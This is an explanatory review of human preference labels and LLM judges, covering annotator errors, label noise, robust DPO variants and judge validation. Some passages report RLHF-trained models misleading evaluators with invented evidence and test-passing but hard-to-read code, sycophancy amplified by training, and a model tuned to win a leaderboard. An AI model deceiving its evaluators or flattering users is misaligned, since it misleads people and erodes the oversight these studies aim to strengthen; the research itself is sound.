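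An annotator can only penalise an error after noticing it. Suppose that one of two responses contains a serious error, that the annotator notices it with probability q, and that an annotator who doesn't notice picks the flawed response with probability s. Then

P(correct response chosen) = q + (1 − q)(1 − s).

If annotators notice 30% of the errors and choose the flawed response in 60% of the remaining cases because it sounds more confident, they choose the correct response 58% of the time. Removing the influence of confident wording would raise that to 65%, while doubling the share of errors noticed would raise it to 76%. In this example, helping annotators find errors improves their choices more than eliminating the bias toward confident wording.

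Sharma and colleagues wrote two responses to each of 266 common misconceptions, one that corrected the user and one that convincingly agreed. Five crowd workers per pair chose between the two without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible. None of these workers had stated the false belief themselves, so their mistakes probably reflect difficulty spotting the falsehood more than a wish for agreement. The researchers had also picked the most persuasive sycophantic response from 4,096 attempts for each misconception, so ordinary wrong answers would probably fool fewer people.

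Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set a time limit. They had 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering judge answers about long passages within three minutes, and ten students with programming experience judge programs within ten. The evaluators judged one output at a time, saying how confident they were that it was correct, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers tested a model before and after RLHF and recorded how often people accepted its wrong answers:

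| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy. The trained models defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators had time to write. The evaluators were making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before.

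Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the training caused much of this change. In the question-answering task, the program cut the passages so short that about 87% no longer contained enough information to find the answer, and the reward model did not see the passage. Under these conditions, the model could learn to sound right but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell.

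They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Their criticism gives good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading by as much as the table suggests. It doesn't account for the human errors, because even before RLHF, motivated evaluators with relevant experience accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong answers. A forced choice between a right and a wrong answer might be easier, because evaluators can check the points where the two contradict each other.

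### Fatigue and annotators who use AI

Tired annotators guess more often. If a fifth of the choices become random, a system with a true win rate of 60% will win only 58% of comparisons, and the evaluator needs about 1.6 times as many judgments to detect the difference. Randomising the order of the pairs stops the guessing from favouring one system. But tired people may also stop reading closely and choose by what they can see at a glance, such as length and headings, and randomising the order wouldn't remove that bias.

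There is little direct evidence of fatigue in comparisons of AI responses. In Popp and colleagues' small study, some of the people who made 280 choices began skimming, but nobody measured how this changed their choices. An evaluator could measure this cheaply by placing some repeated pairs early in the session for half of annotators and late for the others. If response length predicts the late choices better than the early ones, the sessions are too long.

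Annotators may also paste both responses into a chatbot and submit its verdict, so that a label recorded as human is really an LLM judge's. This can make the data look more reliable. Suppose unaided annotators agree with each other, and with a chatbot, on 65% of pairs. If half of the annotators secretly use that chatbot and it always gives the same verdict on a given pair, agreement between annotators rises to 74%, even though fewer of the labels reflect human judgment.

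A language model's preferences can differ from people's. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and asked language models to write answers that would attract different levels of engagement. When asked for more engaging answers, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Popular answers on the sites stood out more for their emotional appeal and memorable wording. This is only indirect evidence of how AI-assisted labels would differ from human ones, because votes on these sites aren't forced choices and the models were writing answers, not judging them.

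It is difficult to prevent annotators from using AI. In their email study, Naveed and Fain disabled pasting in the first-draft box, but participants could still retype a chatbot's text. Judging two long responses in ten seconds is suspicious, but an annotator who uses a chatbot can wait before submitting. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically unusual. That should catch people who vote arbitrarily, but someone who submits a chatbot's careful judgments would probably look like a good voter.

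### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena (then called LMArena), behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users then noticed that the version they could download lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

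LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed that the experimental version gave longer and more engaging answers. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked below several older models.

The voters probably chose sincerely, and many may have enjoyed the experimental version more. The mistake was to treat its rank as evidence about a different model with a different style. The episode suggests how much a developer can gain by tuning a model to voters' tastes, although the two versions may have differed in other ways.

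*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that companies could privately test many versions on Arena and publish only the best score, and that unequal access to Arena's data let some of them tune their models to Arena. In its reply, Arena estimated that choosing the best of 50 tests would add only about 11 Elo points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for the gain. If 50 equally good versions each got 3,000 votes, luck alone would make the highest score about 14 points too high.

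That reply covers lucky scores, which fall when new people vote, but it doesn't cover tuning. A model that has learned to write in a way voters like will keep winning with new voters.

Arena has changed a good deal since. After the Llama 4 episode, it updated its policies to require fair and reproducible evaluations. Its changelog lists several later changes:

- **July 2025:** stronger filters for repeated prompts, which remove about 10% of votes, and for conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to, which make up less than 4%
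- **September 2025:** a "preliminary" label for models that were tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes come in
- **June 2026:** a separate leaderboard for AI agents, based on behaviour such as whether users download the resulting files or ask the model to try again

The "preliminary" label mainly addresses luck and differences between the tested and released versions of a model. Style adjustment can reduce the reward for long, heavily formatted answers, but its original four terms don't include emojis or a cheerful tone. Signals from users' behaviour are harder to influence with charm alone, but they share a weakness with votes, because a user who doesn't notice an error has no reason to ask for another attempt.

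### Testing other remedies

Researchers have tested few of the usual remedies directly on people. One they have tested is asking about different qualities separately, so that good style can't make up for factual errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. It then had them judge several qualities separately, with an Elo score for each. This significantly improved the judgments of language models, especially about factual accuracy. It didn't do the same for crowd workers, and a separate question about accuracy doesn't help people who can't tell whether a statement is true.

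Instead of adjusting the scores, evaluators can compare only responses of similar length. In the made-up example with models A and B, they would keep the 500 comparisons with equally long answers, and A's win rate would again be 50%. But they would also discard every prompt on which A's extra explanation might have been useful. Asking both models for 200 words keeps all the prompts but tests how well the models write to a limit, which may not be how people use them. A cleaner experiment would add padding with no new information to a response, then have people choose between the two versions. Li and colleagues planned randomised trials of length and formatting for this reason.

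More time and access to a search engine should help annotators notice errors, but the evidence is indirect. The graduate students who checked facts for *Chatbot Arena* favoured the stronger model more often than ordinary visitors did, but they also differed from the visitors in other ways. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers, so the questions were answerable. However, those groups had not seen a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

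Another option is to ask annotators to explain their choices. Chakrabarty and colleagues required written reasons, and *PARIKSHA* collected spoken ones, but neither study had a comparison group that gave no reasons, so neither shows whether giving reasons changed the choices. Annotators could also use a chatbot to write their reasons.

A fairly small experiment could test any of these remedies directly. An evaluator could plant known errors in one response of each pair and randomly give half of the annotators more time, a search engine or a box for explaining their choices. If the remedy raised the share of correct choices from 66% to 76%, about 430 independent judgments in each group would be enough to detect the improvement 90% of the time.

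## What unreliable labels do to training and evaluation

The harm that wrong labels do depends on whether the errors are random or all lean the same way. Suppose that a share P of annotators prefers response A to response B, and that each annotator accidentally records the opposite choice with probability ε. Labels for A then come from people who prefer A and record it correctly, and from people who prefer B and slip. Together they make up

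(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

of all labels. If P is 0.8 and ε is 0.16, the labels favour A about 70% of the time. A still wins, as the preferred response always will if ε is below one half. But the margin over 50% shrinks from 30 points to 20, so detecting the preference takes 1/0.68², or about 2.2, times as many labels. By Lee's formula, that means 63 labels instead of 29.

Now suppose that annotators never slip, but give the longer response a constant bonus of 0.52 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If A is the shorter response, an 80% preference for it again turns into 70%. Nobody could tell the two kinds of error apart from that pair alone, but they have different effects on closer pairs:

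| Share who would prefer the shorter response without any error | Labels for it with 16% random flips | Labels for it with a bonus for length |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 64% | 58% |
| 60% | 57% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 37% |

The bonus reverses every comparison in which the shorter response has between 50% and 63% support, however many labels the evaluator collects.

Real flip rates probably vary from pair to pair, so Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) let the probability of a flip depend on features of the pair in *When Human Preferences Flip*. If every flip rate is below one half, the preferred response in each pair is still expected to receive most of the labels, but the observed percentages are no longer a reliable way to compare the strength of preferences across pairs. An 80% preference with 16% flips appears as 70%, while a 75% preference with 4% flips appears as 73%.

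### From the labels to the trained model

A reward model trained on randomly flipped labels learns to predict the preference rate after flipping. With enough data it still ranks responses correctly, but with smaller gaps between their scores. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this by swapping up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF, on top of any existing errors, and training reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap, while halving the larger model's gap took about 33%. For a pair with P = 0.8, the flip formula gives a figure in between, 22%.

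Accuracy on unaltered test pairs hardly changed. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points, and with 30% swapped it was still above 61%. Wu warns that the usual accuracy check misses the damage. Some of this stability is harmless, because random swaps should not change which response the model ranks higher. But the model trained with 10% of labels swapped disagreed with the original model on 11% of test pairs. The accuracy figures imply that about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Retraining on the same labels with a different random seed would probably change some preferences too.

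Random errors in the labels can also cause a systematic error in the model. As the share of swapped labels rose from zero to 30%, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. The model apparently relied more on length, which is easy to learn, because the labels contained less information about quality.

Wu also swapped the labels on only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps. The resulting model disagreed with the original on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the 30% with the largest gaps were swapped. This is worrying because annotators are most likely to err on close pairs. However, the experiment reversed every label in the affected group, whereas people who guessed on those pairs would get half of them right.

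Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the reward models to pick the best, and scored the picks with an uncorrupted reward model. With half the labels swapped, picking the best of 64 was no better than picking at random, as expected from labels with no information. The corrupted model's own scores for its picks still rose with the number of candidates. The highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of four, so a rising reward is not evidence of better answers.

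In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found clear losses at less extreme flip rates. They used reward models to pick the best of 20 answers and had GPT-5 compare each pick with the same language model's ordinary answer. With Llama-3.2-3B on dialogue prompts, the picks won 80.0% of comparisons when the reward model was trained on the original labels, 78.3% when 20% of labels were flipped, and 69.7% when 40% were flipped. With the smaller Qwen-3-1.7B, the win rate fell from 63.4% to 43.9%, so using the reward model was worse than not using one.

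Systematic errors grow during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard form of RLHF, which raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. The ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model writes long and short answers equally often, the answers are equally good, and the reward model has learned the 0.52 bonus for length. With β = 1, the trained model writes long answers 63% of the time, and with β = 5, 93%. Sampling four answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest reward has almost the same effect as β = 5, because at least one of the four is long 94% of the time.

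Shapira and colleagues apply this to agreement with users' false beliefs. Training makes such agreement more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough, even if correcting answers score better on average. In their experiments, agreeing answers often received higher rewards, and the models' behaviour shifted in every configuration. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop training from increasing it. This requires a way to recognise agreement with a false claim, which adjusting for random noise does not provide.

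### Training that allows for wrong labels

Noise-robust training changes the penalty that each label adds, which is normally ℓ(g) = log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the chosen response's lead. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same penalty but calculates g from the language model's own probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a robust version for a known flip rate ε:

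[(1 − ε)ℓ(g) − εℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2ε).

If the better response leads by 1.15, the ordinary penalty is again 0.27 for a right label and 1.43 for a wrong one. With ε = 0.16, the robust penalty is about 0.004 for a right label and 1.70 for a wrong one. Since 84% of labels are right, the average robust penalty is 0.84 × 0.004 + 0.16 × 1.70, or about 0.27. This is exactly the ordinary penalty that clean labels would have produced, so the correction cancels the effect of the errors on average without identifying which labels are wrong.

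ε is hard to determine. The guide puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%, while Wang and colleagues cite 20% to 40%. Wu had 50 people judge pairs from HH-RLHF, and they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If these people and the original annotators were equally accurate and erred independently, about a third of the labels would be wrong, but differences in taste could produce the same agreement rate.

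Wang and colleagues propose a penalty that is less sensitive to this choice:

−log[(e^g + a) / (e^g + 1)], with a = ε / (1 − ε).

In ordinary training, the labels that contradict the model most strongly change it the most, and many of those labels are wrong. The new penalty reduces a label's effect to nothing when the contradiction is extreme. But this means a correct label also has no effect when the model strongly favors the wrong response in the pair.

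They advise setting ε on the high side, and prove that this does no harm if one response in every pair is certain to be preferred. The advice is riskier when tastes differ. With ε at 0.4, the model treats any majority above 60% as unanimous, even a stable 70–30 split.

The table gives win rates against Llama-3.2-3B before preference training, again with GPT-5 as judge. UDPO is Wang and colleagues' method, and Dr. DPO is another robust method.

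| Method | Dialogue, no added flips | Dialogue, 20% | Dialogue, 40% | Summaries, no added flips | Summaries, 20% | Summaries, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Robust DPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

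All the robust methods did much better than ordinary DPO, and the differences among them were small. They also did better on the original labels, without any added flips. Those labels may have contained enough errors to explain this, or the new penalties may help for other reasons, such as preventing overfitting. Because the added flips were random, the results provide little evidence about how the methods handle systematic errors.

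Finding the individual wrong labels is harder than correcting for them on average. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that finding every flipped label from one label per pair requires score gaps that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The gaps must be large because a label from someone who genuinely prefers the less popular response looks exactly like a mistake. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, such labels become rare only when the gaps reach about 9.2, where 99.99% of people agree, and few comparisons between good responses are that one-sided.

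### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

With several labels per pair, a developer can estimate which annotators and which pairs to trust. Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, does this before and during training:

1. It converts every judgment into a vote for A, a vote for B or a tie.
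2. It runs the Dawid-Skene method on the votes, which gives a probability for each of the three answers on every pair and an error pattern for every annotator.
3. It takes the most probable answer as the label and drops the pair if that answer is a tie.
4. It gives each annotator a reliability score, the average probability of a correct vote across the three possible true answers.
5. It measures agreement on each remaining pair. Leaving out tie votes, it adds up the reliability scores behind A and behind B and converts them into shares p and 1 − p. The agreement score s is 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split.
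6. It multiplies the pair's training penalty by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ controls how sharply the weights differ.

Suppose annotators with reliability scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 choose A, and one with a score of 0.5 chooses B. A then has 2.0 of the total 2.5, so p is 0.8 and s is 0.28. With λ = 1, the pair gets a weight of 0.64. A unanimous pair gets 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.50, so even the most contested remaining pairs count more than half as much as unanimous ones.

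Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with two language models and three training methods. An LLM judge compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. RGPO raised 32 of 36 win rates, 15 of them significantly. For Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref with DPO, the results were:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
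|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on majority labels | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without reliability estimation | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the new labels and the dropped ties. The agreement weights did not help on their own, but they did when added to the new labels. The gains were largest with SimPO, a training method that sometimes failed badly on these data. On HelpSteer2, SimPO cut Llama's unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and RGPO raised it only to 25.6%.

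It isn't clear how much the estimates of individual reliability matter. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, so it trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who supplied the third label on a pair, for example, as one person. RGPO still helped, which suggests that dropping contested pairs accounts for part of the gain. Training ordinary DPO on the majority labels of the pairs that RGPO kept would separate the effect of dropping pairs from the effect of estimating reliability.

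### Filtering, weighting, repeating and routing

The simplest remedy is to discard pairs on which annotators disagree. If two people judge each pair and each is wrong 16% of the time, they agree on 73% of pairs, and only 3.5% of the agreed labels are wrong. The discarded 27% include many of the closest comparisons, which a model needs in order to learn fine distinctions, and any pairs on which people have different tastes. Strict filters can discard most of the data. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

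Weighting annotators keeps more pairs but reduces the influence of anyone who often disagrees with the rest. That person may be careless, have unusual taste, or be the only one checking facts. The weights are also unreliable for people who have judged few pairs. Huang and colleagues found that most annotators with very low scores on MultiPref had labelled only a few.

Collecting repeat labels keeps all the existing labels but uses money that could have paid for new prompts. If 16% of labels are flipped at random, a majority of three is wrong about 7% of the time. But one label on each of 3,000 pairs gives almost twice as much information about which of two systems wins more often as three labels on each of 1,000 pairs. Repeats are worth buying when the individual labels matter, or to measure the flip rate. Asking for a written reason is no substitute for repeats. When Wu secretly showed people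 the response they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it, they objected in only 9% of 200 trials.

An evaluator can also have language models judge every item and send people only those on which the models disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* supports this for classifying political texts. On the tasks where people agreed more easily, disagreement among 13 models averaged 0.075 when three human coders were unanimous and 0.250 when the coders were split, on a scale where 0.5 means the models divided evenly. Reviewing difficult items can also expose unclear instructions. Revising the instructions for one task raised Krippendorff's alpha among the human coders from 0.27 to 0.64.

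If people review only the pairs on which the models disagree, nobody checks for errors that all the models share, so people should also judge a random sample. That sample can then be used to correct the overall result. Suppose an LLM judge prefers system A in 62% of 5,000 comparisons. On a random 500 of them, the judge prefers A in 61% and people prefer it in 55%. Subtracting the six-point difference from 62% gives a corrected win rate of 56%.

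### Is human agreement a ceiling for LLM judges?

Researchers often treat the rate at which people agree with each other as the highest rate at which an LLM judge can agree with them. As with Lv and colleagues' experts, this holds if people guess on contested pairs but not if they make independent errors. If each person errs on 16% of pairs, two people agree 73% of the time, but a perfect judge agrees with either of them 84% of the time. A judge that agrees with either of them 80% of the time is right on 94% of pairs.

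A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being better at recognising quality. If 70% of people prefer one response in every pair and 30% prefer the other, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time. A judge that always picks the more popular response agrees with a random person 70% of the time, even though that response may be popular because of its length rather than its quality.

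The better LLM judges often agree with people about as closely as people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges on 1,994 items with three human labels each. The average kappa was 0.801 between people and 0.806 between GPT-4.5 and people, a difference too small to show that GPT-4.5 was the better judge. In *Observational Equivalence*, all but the weakest model had alphas of 0.47 to 0.64 with the human coders on the more reliable tasks, where the coders' alpha with each other was 0.61. On the less reliable tasks, the models scored 0.29 to 0.44 and the coders 0.28.

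LLM judges also match human labels more often on items where people agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts matched the human label on 93% of the unanimous items and did worse on the others. But a low score on contested items is hard to interpret because the reference label may be wrong. Agreement rates from two datasets can differ simply because one has less reliable labels.

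### When more than one answer is reasonable

Forced-choice reference labels can lead an evaluator to select the wrong LLM judge even if nobody makes a mistake. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which one person considers several ratings reasonable. Their "forced choice" requires one rating, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", though their analysis also covers choices between two responses. The alternative, a response set, lets people mark every rating that could reasonably apply.

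Suppose that 30 of 100 comments are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly harmless, and 30 are toxic only on one reasonable reading. People who must give one answer call the arguable comments harmless. Judge X sorts the comments into the same three groups as people do, but calls the arguable ones toxic when it must choose, so it agrees with people on 70 comments. Judge Y calls the arguable ones harmless when it must choose, but misses 15 clearly toxic comments, so it agrees on 85. An evaluator who chooses the judge with the higher agreement would select Judge Y. But if a moderator wants to remove anything arguably toxic and lets the judges mark both answers, Judge X would give the right decision on all 100 comments and Judge Y on only 85.

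Guerdan and colleagues compared eight language models as judges on 11 rating tasks and found that the models differed widely in how they resolved such cases. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by forced-choice agreement. When the judges were compared by response sets instead, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. Across the tasks, response sets were a better basis for selecting a judge than any forced-choice measure.

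The researchers had real response sets from the models but not from people, so they simulated the human ones, varying how often someone who gave one answer would also have accepted the other. The experiment shows how large the problem could be, but not how large it usually is. Measures that compare the full distributions of human and model ratings did nearly as well as response sets when few people would have accepted both answers.

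The researchers also prove that one can't identify the response sets from forced choices alone, unless the instructions give people a distinct answer for every combination of acceptable ratings. In a pairwise comparison, a clearly defined tie option would meet this condition. If the forced-choice labels already exist, collecting both formats for about 100 items recovers most of the lost accuracy.

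### A test for replacing annotators

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a model represents a group of annotators as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees more with the rest. Suppose three people choose A, A and B, and the model chooses A. With the third person left out, the model agrees with both of the others and the third person agrees with neither, so the model wins. With the first person left out, the model and that person each agree with one of the other two, which counts as a success for both.

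For each person, the test compares the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person with the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Because the model is cheaper, Calderon and colleagues subtract an allowance from the person's share of 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. The model beats a person if its share is significantly higher than this reduced share, after correcting for multiple tests. It passes if it beats at least half of the people.

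On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed, in some cases only after seeing example answers. No model passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared two chatbot conversations, although GPT-4o matched the majority of the three experts there on 68% of items. Each expert had judged only about 82 items on average, and a model that judges well can still fail when there is too little data.

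A model can pass the test even if it is somewhat worse than a person. If an expert does at least as well as the model on 85% of items, and the model does at least as well as the expert on 70%, the 15-point gap is within the allowance. Calderon and colleagues prove that for discrete labels, the best possible judge under this test always gives the majority answer. The test therefore can't detect an error that most annotators share, and a judge that corrected the error would score worse.

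### Judges that agree more with the crowd

The result of any such check also depends on which people supplied the labels. Jha had three openly available models judge up to 2,500 MultiPref comparisons each, showing every pair in both orders. On the pairs where a judge gave the same verdict both times, all three agreed more with crowd workers than with experts:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers | Difference |
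|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

In Jha's planned main analysis, which included the other pairs and combined the verdicts from both orders, the differences were smaller, at 2.2 to 4.3 points. For two of the judges, the results were compatible with no difference.

Jha first tried to explain the judges' lean toward the crowd by noise in the labels. Under that explanation, judges that changed their verdicts less often when the order changed would have had a larger lean. But the judge that changed its verdict most often had the largest lean, and the steadiest had the smallest, so Jha withdrew the explanation. The models may have learned crowd workers' preferences from their training data, but Jha couldn't test this because the sources of those data are not public.

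Other details of the set-up mattered more than the choice of annotators. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the winner in 24% to 45% of comparisons, depending on the judge. When Jha changed only the required format of one judge's verdicts, the answer stayed the same in 47% of 500 comparisons.
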